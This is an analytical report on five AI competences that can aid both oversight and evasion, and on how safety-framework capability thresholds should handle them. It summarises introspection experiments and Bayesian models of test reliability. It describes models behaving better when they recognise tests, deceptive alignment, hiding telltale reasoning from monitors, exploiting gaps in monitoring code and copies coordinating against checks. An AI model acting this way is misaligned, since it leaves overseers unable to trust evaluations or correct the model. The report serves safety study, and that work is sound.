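# AI capabilities that serve both safety and risk, and how capability thresholds should treat them

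## Capability thresholds and the five competences in question

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or a regulator, requires further safeguards. Developers set most of these thresholds in safety frameworks, published policies that list the abilities they worry about and what they will do when a model has one. The best-known thresholds concern abilities that few people would miss if models lacked them, such as guiding a novice in making a biological weapon. It is harder to set thresholds for dual-use capabilities, which can protect as well as harm. Self-knowledge, calibration, persuasion, theory of mind and code understanding are five such capabilities that bear on oversight, the means by which people check, correct or stop an AI system. Each can help people oversee a model, but can also help the model, or someone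 using it, to deceive people or evade their checks.

A model's ability to recognise tests can help evaluators improve them, but it can also make the results less reliable. Both effects appeared in autumn 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a system card, a technical report on the model's abilities and behaviour. One test looked for political sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever a user believes. Fortune (2025) reported that the evaluators themselves thought the test somewhat clumsy and that the model also objected to it. The model wrote that people don't really change their minds this way, that it thought it was being tested, and that it would prefer honesty about what was going on. This criticism was fair and useful. But Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quoted another line from the system card: the model had recognised many of the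 tests of its conduct as tests, and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation". If the good conduct depends on that recognition, the results overstate how well the model behaves, and users may see worse behaviour.

Recognising a test can distort a model's behaviour in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, allows for a model that behaves well because it is being tested and for one that behaves badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Developers have also found a use for models' remarks about being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared how often Beam said it was in a test during safety evaluations and during real use, and took a high rate in the evaluations as a sign that the scenarios were contrived. It added that a lack of such remarks proves nothing, since a model may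 recognise a test without mentioning it. If a rule treated this recognition purely as a danger, the easiest way to comply would be to train models not to make the remarks, and developers would lose a way to spot contrived scenarios.

### How an if-then commitment works

Most thresholds belong to an if-then commitment, a promise to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay if they are not. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped the testing organisation METR develop the idea in 2023, gave the fullest early account of it in a September 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. His worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons.

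A capability threshold begins with a threat described concretely enough to debate, such as that a model might stand in for an expert adviser on weapons production. Karnofsky argued that some of these weapons need neither a large budget nor materials that are especially hard to get. The main limit is expertise, which is scarce, and few of the people who have it would want to use it to make weapons. A model that supplied the expertise to anyone who asked would remove that limit.

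The threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, comes next. His is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 per cent. This tripwire is defined by a harmful outcome, so a model can know a great deal of biology without reaching it.

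Nobody can test for that outcome directly. The ideal experiment would give one group of novices the model and another group only textbooks and search engines, and count how many in each group succeeded, which would mean making the weapons. Karnofsky described a series of substitutes:

- Participants attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that involve nothing dangerous.
- A human expert plays the part of a future model over a chat channel, so that researchers learn which steps defeat novices and where advice helps most.
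- The model answers questions that are strictly easier than the real task. This was the commonest kind of test when he wrote.

A model that fails the easy questions is unlikely to make a good adviser, but passing them doesn't show that it would. Testers also have to work hard to bring out a model's best performance, because a different prompt, further training or extra tools could uncover an ability that a casual test missed. For the same reason, a developer can leave a buffer by acting when results suggest that the model is near the threshold.

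The example requires two safeguards. First, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and a red team, a group that tries to break the protections, must test this. Second, the developer must guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who obtains them can undo the training that makes it refuse. If the developer cannot yet do both, it should neither deploy the model nor store it. In practice, that means halting further development once there are warning signs.

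This arrangement is appealing because it places no new burden on models below the threshold except the tests, so harmless work can go on at its own pace. People who expect dangerous models soon can support the commitment because they expect it to take effect, while people who think such models are far off can support it because they expect it to require little more than some evaluations. Karnofsky acknowledged that testing will probably never rule out a dangerous ability completely, that voluntary promises will not hold companies back from large commercial opportunities, and that the method suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

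Some of this has since come true. Anthropic (2026), which had built its own policy on if-then commitments in 2023, said the policy had pushed it to develop stronger protections against weapons misuse. It also found pre-set capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected, even for weapons, where everyone agrees that more capability is worse. Its models passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high.

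### The five competences

| Competence | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Accurate information about the model's own abilities, tendencies and internal states | A model warns that it tends to miscount the rows of long tables, and it does |
| Calibration | A match between how confident the model is and how often it is right | Of the answers a model gives with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 in 100 are correct |
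| Persuasion | The ability to change what people believe or do | A chatbot convinces a hesitant patient to keep a screening appointment |
| Theory of mind | The ability to work out what others believe, want and know | A model notices that a user about to delete a folder wrongly believes there is a backup |
| Code understanding | The ability to work out what software does and where it fails | A model reads a billing program and finds the line that charges some customers twice |

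Self-knowledge is closely related to situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances, such as whether it is being trained, tested or deployed. Evaluation awareness, the recognition of a test that Sonnet 4.5 displayed, is one part of situational awareness. A model can have self-knowledge without situational awareness, since it may have accurate information about its weakness in arithmetic and none about whether the current conversation is a test. Definitions in the literature often combine the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines situational awareness broadly enough to cover a model's information about itself and about how people can modify it. It also notes that such definitions refer only to outputs and their effects, and assume nothing about consciousness. This report uses "know" and "aware"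 only in that sense when describing a model.

Calibration has an exact definition. For every level of confidence *p*, the share of correct answers among those the model gives with confidence *p* should equal *p*:

P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*

Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that gets half its answers right and assigns 50 per cent confidence to each is perfectly calibrated but not very useful.

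Persuasion is hard to separate from deception and manipulation. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies speakers as deceivers rather than persuaders if they urge a claim on others without acting as though it were true. This test catches lying but misses some manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. For example, a speaker who acts on a claim can still wear someone down into accepting it. Persuasion, deception and manipulation all involve the ability to change minds, so measuring how far opinions move will not distinguish them.

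Researchers already associate some of the five with danger. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, groups self-knowledge, theory of mind and situational awareness as abilities that let a model notice an opportunity to deceive, and lists persuasion as one means of deceiving. Bengio and colleagues list theory of mind, persuasion and situational awareness among the capabilities relevant to losing control of AI. Their list, which is not meant to be complete, omits calibration and code understanding.

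### Capability, propensity and affordance

A capability is what a system can do under ideal conditions, when people have drawn out its best performance and given it enough resources. A propensity is what it tends to do under real conditions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, makes this distinction and adds a third term, affordances, for the resources and opportunities a setting offers. A model may be able to write a misleading email, but it cannot send one without access to an email system. The *Playbook* treats permissions separately (a model might have access to a social media site but no authority to post there), though a broader sense of affordance that includes tools, permissions and access is usually enough.

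In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the capability is telling a test from real use. Whether the model then mentions the test, quietly behaves better or carries on as before is a matter of propensity. How much this matters depends on the model's affordances, since a model that can alter a company's software has much more opportunity to exploit the knowledge than one that answers trivia. Evaluators have begun to measure these parts separately. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) counts how often models mention being in a test without any prompting, and separately asks them directly to sort test material from real use. The sorting exercise measures the capability. The count of spontaneous mentions is closer to a measure of propensity, and a model that rarely mentions tests may still sort the material well.

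Bengio and colleagues say that a serious loss of control requires three factors together: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice likewise requires AI developers to examine propensities and affordances as well as capabilities.

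Thresholds have rested so heavily on capability mainly because it looks like the easiest of the three to determine. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes capability tests as pushing a model to its limit, and propensity tests as recording what it does by default. A model that recognises a propensity test may not show its default behaviour. Even capability tests can only confirm that a model has an ability, never prove that it lacks one.

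### Where the weapons pattern stops fitting

A threshold on a capability scale works if danger rises along the scale. Weapons advice meets that condition. With propensities and affordances held fixed, a model that is better at walking a novice through an attack is more dangerous, and nobody needs the skill for anything else.

A small gain in any of the five competences changes overall risk by the extra harm it makes possible through deception, evasion or misuse, minus the harm it prevents by improving oversight. The result can be positive for one model and negative for another with the same score, depending on how each tends to behave and where people deploy it. A high score therefore does not show whether a developer should restrict the model or rely on it more. Crossing a threshold also brings expensive safeguards and delays, which gives developers a reason to keep a model below it. That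 incentive is the purpose of a threshold for weapons advice, but a threshold for calibration could lead to models whose stated confidence people can trust less.

The problem has already come up in practice. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a given use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, because that would take both situational awareness and great skill at stealth, and the model lacked enough of one or the other. The company therefore did not have to prove that the model's aims were good, which is harder. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers observed that customers want situational awareness and some of the traits underlying stealth, so the developer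 will be working to increase the abilities whose absence the safety case relies on. They asked for a statement of what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

One argument for still basing thresholds on capability is that a mechanism built for one purpose can serve another. For this reason, *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* sets safeguards by what a piece of research could enable, regardless of what its makers intend. A model keeps its abilities when it passes to someone with different intentions. But the argument is stronger for deliberately deceptive systems, which are the paper's subject, than for an ability such as reading code. *The Loss of Control Playbook* doubts that capability thresholds are usable yet for loss of control, because researchers don't agree on which capabilities matter, at what level each becomes critical, or how to count several that are harmless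 alone but risky together. It recommends limiting affordances and permissions in the meantime. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses another option, differential progress, which means advancing skills that reliably favour honest cooperation before those that serve deception equally well. Experiments are needed to test whether these skills can be separated.

Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the problem. Theory can explain why one competence would serve both safety and risk, but not how much it adds to either. Laboratory experiments can establish that a model has self-knowledge or situational awareness, though often under conditions designed to elicit it. They are a weaker guide to how often these competences matter in ordinary use. Calibration can be measured directly wherever the right answers are available. Psychological tests of theory of mind show whether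 a model solves problems devised for people, but not whether it would do as well in an unfamiliar situation. For persuasion, randomised trials can measure the effect on real people's opinions, at least over the period of the trial. Code understanding has both benchmarks, which compare models on fixed tasks, and a record of use in the field, where attackers and defenders have the same tools. Training experiments come closest to testing whether the useful side of a competence can survive the removal of the risky one. Safety frameworks show what developers have promised, and the history of thresholds that models reached or neared shows what developers did when those promises applied.

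## The theoretical argument: why one competence serves both oversight and evasion

Explaining something well and lying both require a speaker to work out what the listener already believes. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, describes both uses of this ability in language models. A model that infers how much a user understands can pitch an explanation at the right level and leave out what the user already knows. It could also use the same inference to predict which omissions the user won't notice.

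All five competences have an operation of this sort at their core.

| Competence | Shared operation | Use in oversight | Use in evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Predicting the model's own behaviour | The model tells a supervisor which tasks it is likely to get wrong | The model avoids tasks on which it would give itself away |
| Calibration | Estimating the chance that an answer or action will succeed | It passes doubtful answers to a person | It breaks a rule only when it is likely to get away with it |
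| Persuasion | Predicting which message will change a listener's mind | It gets a busy engineer to take a real fault seriously | It convinces the engineer that the fault is harmless |
| Theory of mind | Inferring what another person believes and wants | It notices that a reviewer has misread a result, and says so | It notices the misreading and takes advantage of it |
| Code understanding | Working out what a program does in cases its author did not foresee | It finds a gap in a monitoring program so that engineers can close it | It uses the gap |

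Calibration fits the pattern least well. Estimating one's chances is useful for both good and bad purposes, but calibration is usually measured from the confidence a model states. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways such statements could mislead, including feigned certainty, concealed doubt and confidence pitched to what the recipient expects. A model that did any of these often enough would become badly calibrated on those answers, so a good calibration score is partly evidence of candour, at least on the questions tested.

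Self-knowledge can also help multiple copies of a model evade oversight together. *AI Deception* describes a hypothetical case in which identical copies coordinate without communicating, because each can predict the others by predicting itself. A developer who uses one copy to check another's work is relying on the two not to coordinate in this way.

Street reviews some human evidence on theory of mind. Children become more cooperative as the ability develops, but the ringleaders among school bullies are better at reading minds than their followers, their victims and the children who defend the victims. In simulated negotiations, software agents scored higher the more layers of belief they could model ("I think that you think that I think"), up to five layers, which is also about where most people reach their limit. The studies of children are correlational, so they don't show that reading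 minds makes anyone kind or cruel. They do suggest that an agent that understands people better won't necessarily treat them better.

### Abilities that deception needs

Researchers who study deception start from the harm and ask what capabilities a system needs to cause it. *AI Deception* describes deception as the product of an incentive, a set of capabilities and a trigger, such as a gap in supervision. The capabilities it lists include persuasion, the abilities that let a model notice an opportunity, tool use, and planning, which keeps a false story consistent over time. Roughly, it counts a signal as deceptive, whatever the sender's intentions, if the signal leaves the receiver with a belief that doesn't match the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the sender stands to benefit.

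If deception is a product of three factors, a capable system with no incentive to deceive won't do so. But the survey also claims that sufficiently capable systems with an incentive inevitably deceive when something triggers them, and that nobody can remove deception from an advanced model without damaging its core intelligence. A list of preconditions supports neither of these much stronger claims. An elaborate lie also requires memory and grammar, but most people who could lie convincingly to their doctor don't.

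More competence can reduce some kinds of deception and worsen others. Shi and colleagues imagine a model that wrongly tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts and have produced a plausible sentence, training may have rewarded it for agreeing with people, or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. Shi and colleagues call the deception behavioural if it is a side effect of training, and strategic if the model selects the falsehood to advance an objective. Better calibration would help a model that lacks the facts to admit it. But if a model has an objective of its own, a better estimate of what the user will believe helps it deceive. Shi and colleagues recommend calibration and changes to training rewards for behavioural deception, and include limits on situational awareness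 among the remedies for strategic deception.

### Which uses gain more

Cooperative AI, a field that studies how AI systems and people can achieve joint gains, starts from the benefits of these same abilities. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) finds that many of the skills cooperation requires can also be used to coerce. Understanding others also reveals their weaknesses. An agent that learns to send messages that others believe can also send false ones, and an agent that can commit itself to an action can make credible threats as well as credible promises. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of an online course, extends the point to essentially every capability that gives influence over others. It adds that such influence is much more dangerous in a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

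*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* nevertheless hypothesizes that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. One of its arguments is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out. If two chess players both take lessons, neither gains much on the other, but if two people both get better at cooperating, each is better off.

The gains cancel out only if both the model and its overseers improve, and a model may get better at predicting its reviewers while the reviewers stay the same. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become harder as the gap between a system and its overseers widens, so they plan to use AI for part of the oversight. Under that plan, progress in code understanding would improve the monitor as well as the model it watches, but developers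 would need grounds for trusting the monitor.

Some skills may inherently favour cooperation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests cheap talk as an example, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody. Listeners can ignore messages they find unrewarding, so skill at cheap talk should help cooperation more than coercion. This protects a supervisor only if the supervisor can tell when a model's explanations have stopped being helpful, and a persuasive model might keep the supervisor from noticing. The paper's other candidates, such as trusted mediators and hardware that can verify observations, seem more robust because they rely less on the listener's judgement of the speaker.

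At the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2022 seminar *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that the foundation should aim for differential progress, advancing the reliably cooperative skills first, and that this requires a rigorous way to measure such progress. One reply is that holding back the dual-use skills achieves little. *Cooperative AI*, a newcomer's essay on the field, accepts that deception needs these skills but points out that people outside the field are developing them anyway. On this view, the field should study the skills as they emerge and encourage their beneficial uses.

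Behind the talk of differential progress is an older principle, differential technology development. Nick Bostrom proposed it in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival and applied it to AI in a 2014 book, and Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, worked it up into a proposal for governments and funders. The idea is to reduce risk by influencing the order in which technologies arrive: delay those that increase a risk and hurry along those that reduce it. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), changed the name and kept the idea. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives examples of three kinds of technology worth hurrying:

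- Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as carbon capture does for a fossil fuel power plant.
- Defensive technologies reduce the danger without modifying its source. Sandberg puts seat belts here.
- Substitutes bring the same benefits at less risk, as clean energy does.

Encryption is the clearest current case. Future quantum computers could break most of today's codes, so researchers are hurrying to deploy resistant codes before those computers arrive.

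The principle fits the five competences awkwardly. A government can subsidise solar panels while closing coal plants because the two are separate, but both uses of theory of mind arrive in the same model. Sandberg expects the principle to work less well for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and mixed. Developers have more control over the order in which abilities are used than over the order in which they appear. For example, a company could use a code-reading model in its own monitoring before it gives similar models broad access to its systems. Shah and colleagues propose similar measures, such as restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and using AI to rapidly patch flaws in critical infrastructure.

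### An illustrative model

A little arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that a developer is considering a small step up in some competence. With probability *p*, the AI model is misaligned. If it is aligned, the step brings a gain *g*, through better oversight and more useful work. If it is misaligned, the step brings a cost *h*, through more effective deception or evasion. The expected net effect is:

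(1 − *p*)*g* − *ph*

This equals zero at the break-even point:

*p* = *g* / (*g* + *h*)

The step is worth taking only below that probability. If *g* is 2 and *h* is 38, the break-even point is 2/40, or 5 per cent. For a model with a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned, the expected gain is 1.98 − 0.38 = 1.6. At a 10 per cent chance, the step has an expected loss of 2, since 1.8 − 3.8 = −2.

The break-even point depends only on the ratio of *h* to *g*. It is 5 per cent if the harm is 19 times the gain, as here, 1 per cent if the harm is 99 times the gain, and 50 per cent if the two are equal. So two people can agree about what theory of mind does and still disagree about whether to restrict it, because one is thinking of an embarrassing lie and the other of a catastrophe.

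Doctors have long used the same reasoning. *The threshold model revisited* describes the version by Pauker and Kassirer, who looked for the probability of disease at which giving a treatment and withholding it are equally good. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes that probability as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who does not. If restricting an AI model is the treatment and misalignment is the disease, then *B* is the harm avoided, *h*, and *H* is the benefit lost, *g*, so the formula becomes *g*/(*g* + *h*). Doctors can usually take *B* and *H* from published evidence, but AI developers have no comparable evidence for *g* and *h*.

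### What a passed test is worth

Developers can't observe *p*, so they test models for misaligned behaviour and treat a pass as reassurance. How much reassurance it gives depends on the share of misaligned models that the test misses. Call that share *m*, and suppose for now that aligned models always pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is misaligned, given that it has passed, is:

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

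If 50 of 1,000 models are misaligned, *p* starts at 5 per cent. A test that misses 10 per cent of misaligned models lets 5 of them through along with the 950 aligned ones, so about 0.5 per cent of the models that pass are misaligned. If the test misses 80 per cent, it lets 40 through and about 4 per cent of the models that pass are misaligned, although the developer sees the same result in both cases.

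With *g* at 2 and *h* at 38, the step in competence had an expected value of zero before the test. A pass raises that value to about 1.8 on the better test and 0.4 on the worse one. If *h* were 78, the break-even point would be 2.5 per cent, and only a pass on the better test could bring a model below it.

The competences affect *m*. *Institutional AI* (2026) points out that as models get better at recognising evaluations, high scores become consistent with both genuine alignment and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while keeping other aims. If better recognition of tests raises the miss rate from 10 to 80 per cent, the chance that a passing model is misaligned rises from 0.5 to 4 per cent, even though no model's aims have changed. Developers of aligned models are also worse off, because a pass no longer gives them much reason to rely on their models.

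Developers can also raise the miss rate by accident. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that efforts to detect deception may select for systems that are good at hiding it, unless developers also remove underlying traits such as self-preservation. Shah and colleagues similarly caution against training a model on a monitor's verdicts, because the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it. Narrow tests also raise the miss rate. Of the 50 deception benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed, all tested for fabrication, but only 18 per cent tested for omission and only three touched on true statements that mislead. A model that misled people purely by selective emphasis would pass most of them.

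Running more tests helps only if they miss different misaligned models. If two tests each miss 10 per cent of misaligned models, and their misses are independent, only 1 per cent of misaligned models will pass both. If the same 10 per cent pass both, perhaps because they recognise both tests, the second test catches no models that the first one missed.

The assumption that aligned models always pass is also generous, but dropping it mostly changes what a failure means. Suppose that one aligned model in ten fails the better test because some of its questions are clumsy. A model that passes still has only about a 0.6 per cent chance of being misaligned. A failure would have proved misalignment under the original assumption, but now it implies a chance of about 32 per cent, which is high enough to justify investigating the model but too low to condemn it.

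### Weak points in the argument

Nobody knows *g* or *h*. Estimating them would require measuring a reviewer's saved hours and a severe accident on the same scale, and both values vary with a model's affordances. Nobody can look up *p* as a frequency either, the way a doctor can look up how common a disease is. Misalignment may also come in degrees or appear only in some settings, and a single yes-or-no probability doesn't capture that.

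A more serious difficulty is that *p* may depend on the competence. *The threshold model revisited* treats this as a separate case in medicine, where probabilities and outcomes aren't always independent. For AI, the dependence could go either way. Better self-knowledge might let developers find and correct a wrong aim earlier, which would lower *p*. *AI Deception* suggests the opposite for situational awareness, because a model that earns reward by exploiting flaws in its training may come to do so deliberately as its awareness grows.

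Small changes of this kind can outweigh the step's other effects. Suppose the step raises *p* from 1 to 1.5 per cent. With *g* at 2 and *h* at 38, the original formula gives a gain of 1.4 at the new probability. But the step has also raised the chance of having a misaligned model by half a percentage point. If an aligned model was already worth 400 more than a misaligned one on the same scale, that increase subtracts 2, turning the gain of 1.4 into a loss of 0.6. Comparing *p* with the break-even point of 5 per cent would not have revealed this loss, because *p* stays well below it.

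Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI system is. A swindler who wants help with a persuasive letter is best served by a model that does what its users ask. The harm from misuse must therefore be subtracted from the formula's gain term. If the expected harm from misuse of an otherwise aligned model is 1, the net gain *g* drops from 2 to 1 and the break-even point falls from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. If that harm is 2 or more, the step is not worthwhile at any probability of misalignment.

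Reducing *p* may also make misuse worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that alignment need not do so in principle. Shah and colleagues would address misuse by restricting access to dangerous capabilities and monitoring for users who try to abuse them, and misalignment by treating the model itself as an untrusted insider. Even if a test finds no hidden aims in a model, its users may still misuse it.

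The argument from shared operations also applies to abilities as general as reading, which serves both oversight and evasion but which nobody proposes a threshold for. The five competences differ from reading in that each bears directly on something oversight relies on, such as a model's account of itself, a reviewer's beliefs or the software that does the checking. That is a reason to examine them, but it doesn't show how large the harm is or how often a model would cause it.

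Theory also can't settle whether a trained model can keep an operation without its harmful use. Shah and colleagues write that removing a dangerous capability altogether has so far been technically elusive, and may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical. Another approach is to discourage only the harmful use. If that works, a model could keep the theory of mind that makes its explanations clear and still not deceive anyone. It won't work if *AI Deception* is right that deception is bound up with intelligence itself. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, asks for both theoretical and experimental work on how far beneficial capabilities can be developed separately from harmful ones, which it treats as an open question.

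## Laboratory experiments on what models know about themselves and their situation

In 2024 Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark that tests seven components of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. For one component, according to *EvalDetectBench*, the model decides whether a short passage comes from a test or from real use. In another task, the model predicts the tokens (words or pieces of words) it would produce. All the models in the original study beat chance, but even the highest scorer, Claude 3 Opus, was far behind people on some tasks.

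A model can score well for uninteresting reasons. For example, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) note in *Looking Inward* that GPT-4o can correctly name itself and its maker, probably because it learned these facts from its training data or its instructions. Scores can also depend on how a question is worded. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reworded the dataset's questions about whether developers were watching, without changing their meaning. Even the mildest rewording made 13 of 36 models significantly less accurate. Researchers have since tried to devise questions that a model can't answer by repeating what it has read or by spotting a familiar format.

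### Predicting and describing one's own behaviour

Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples for both. If the examples were the only source of information, the first model would have no consistent advantage in predicting itself.

The questions were about how a model would respond to a hypothetical prompt. For example, a model might be given the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second letter of the next word it would write. If that word was "Fuji", the right answer was "u". The model had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. The researchers then gave it the same words in a separate conversation to check what it wrote. They trained the models on six datasets and tested them on six others, so the models could not rely on memorised answers.

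Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. Similarly, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 per cent of the time. More examples did not close the gap. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, with no questions about itself and no description of the change. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time.

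Even so, the models were wrong more often than right. Before the special training, they did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. After it, they still couldn't beat that guess on questions about longer pieces of writing, such as the tone of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model internally simulates its next word or so and bases its answer on that, which wouldn't work for a whole story. They also tested a question closer to the concerns of oversight, which was whether Llama would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time, so a developer could have used either model for a warning about that weakness.

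Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for the same advantage without training models for the task. Their models had to predict, for instance, a word up to ten places ahead in their own answer. On average, the models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. In another task, models had to predict, without reasoning, which side of a moral dilemma they would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has access to its longer-term decisions. But asking for a prediction may simply have prompted a more careful answer. In their own study of a smaller model, this request made the model spread its attention more widely over the dilemma.

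The same paper acknowledges that this ability can help or harm safety. A model that can foresee a rule violation a few words ahead can steer away from it, but it might also keep telltale words out of the written reasoning that people monitor.

Models are very good at grammar, but a test of whether they can introspect about it gave a less encouraging result. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared their answers with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. A model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models. The study controlled for similarity between models, because similar models can predict each other well without either having privileged access to itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence for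 privileged access mixed.

Models can also describe tendencies they picked up in training. In January 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a habit, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code. The models could describe the habit when asked, although the examples never stated it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reviews this and similar work and concludes more cautiously that models can sometimes articulate what they have implicitly learned.

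Plunkett and colleagues made it even harder for models to answer from general knowledge. They trained models to weigh the features of a decision by randomly generated amounts, which could not be guessed from books, and the models then reported the amounts accurately (described in Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026, *Can LLMs Introspect?*). The models may still have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing their current processing. For many purposes this difference doesn't matter to a supervisor, since a model that has only stored the fact that it writes insecure code can still give a useful warning.

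### Detecting a concept planted in a model's activations

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, work that Anthropic first released in October 2025, tested whether models can report on their processing as it happens. Lindsey manipulated activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model handles text. The experiment had three steps:

1. Record the activations while the model prepares to answer a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. What remains is a pattern that represents bread.
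2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its processing, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the pattern on some trials and not on others.

The addition itself is simple. If *h* stands for the activations at some point, *v* for the pattern and *α* for the strength of the injection, the model continues with

*h* + *αv*

in place of *h*. The text is identical with and without the injection, so nothing the model remembers from its training could tell it which kind of trial it is in. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept, because a model that has just written "bread" for no reason could work out the rest by reading its own words. As a further control, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose usual answer was no. The model did not start answering yes.

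Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. None of the production models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting an injection of "ocean" but added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections made it lose track of the task. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection. Even in successful trials, the model may have invented details about how the injected thought felt.

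In another experiment, closer to something that happens in practice, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant it. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into the activations before that point, the model tended to accept the word as intended, so its answer apparently depended on its earlier activations as well as the transcript. A model that can reliably detect inserted text this way could alert people to tampering. It could also recognize some tests by detecting that an evaluator has written part of its reply.

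Follow-up work has found a mechanism behind the detection but has also weakened the interpretation of it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the mechanism in open models, whose internals anyone can inspect. Some features inside the network respond to the injection and suppress others that produce a default "no". Models that had only completed their initial training on text could not tell injected trials from ordinary ones. The ability appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after training to imitate good answers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also supports a causal link between changes inside the model and its reports.

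Ordinary questioning brings out only part of this ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that suppressing the internal direction associated with refusals raised detection in Google's Gemma 3 27B from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The paper suggests that models learn in training to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this masks some true detections. A model's "no" is therefore weak evidence that it has no information to report.

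Singh and colleagues doubt that the models are reporting on their activations. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but its activations were left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, also reported injected thoughts in many of these trials. Neither could reliably tell interference through the prompt from interference with its activations when offered both as answers. The models may have been detecting that something was unusual, whatever its source. Singh and colleagues add that a one-line program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number grew too large, and nobody would credit it with self-monitoring. Detecting that something is unusual might still be useful to a supervisor, but a model would need to do much more to report a hidden aim.

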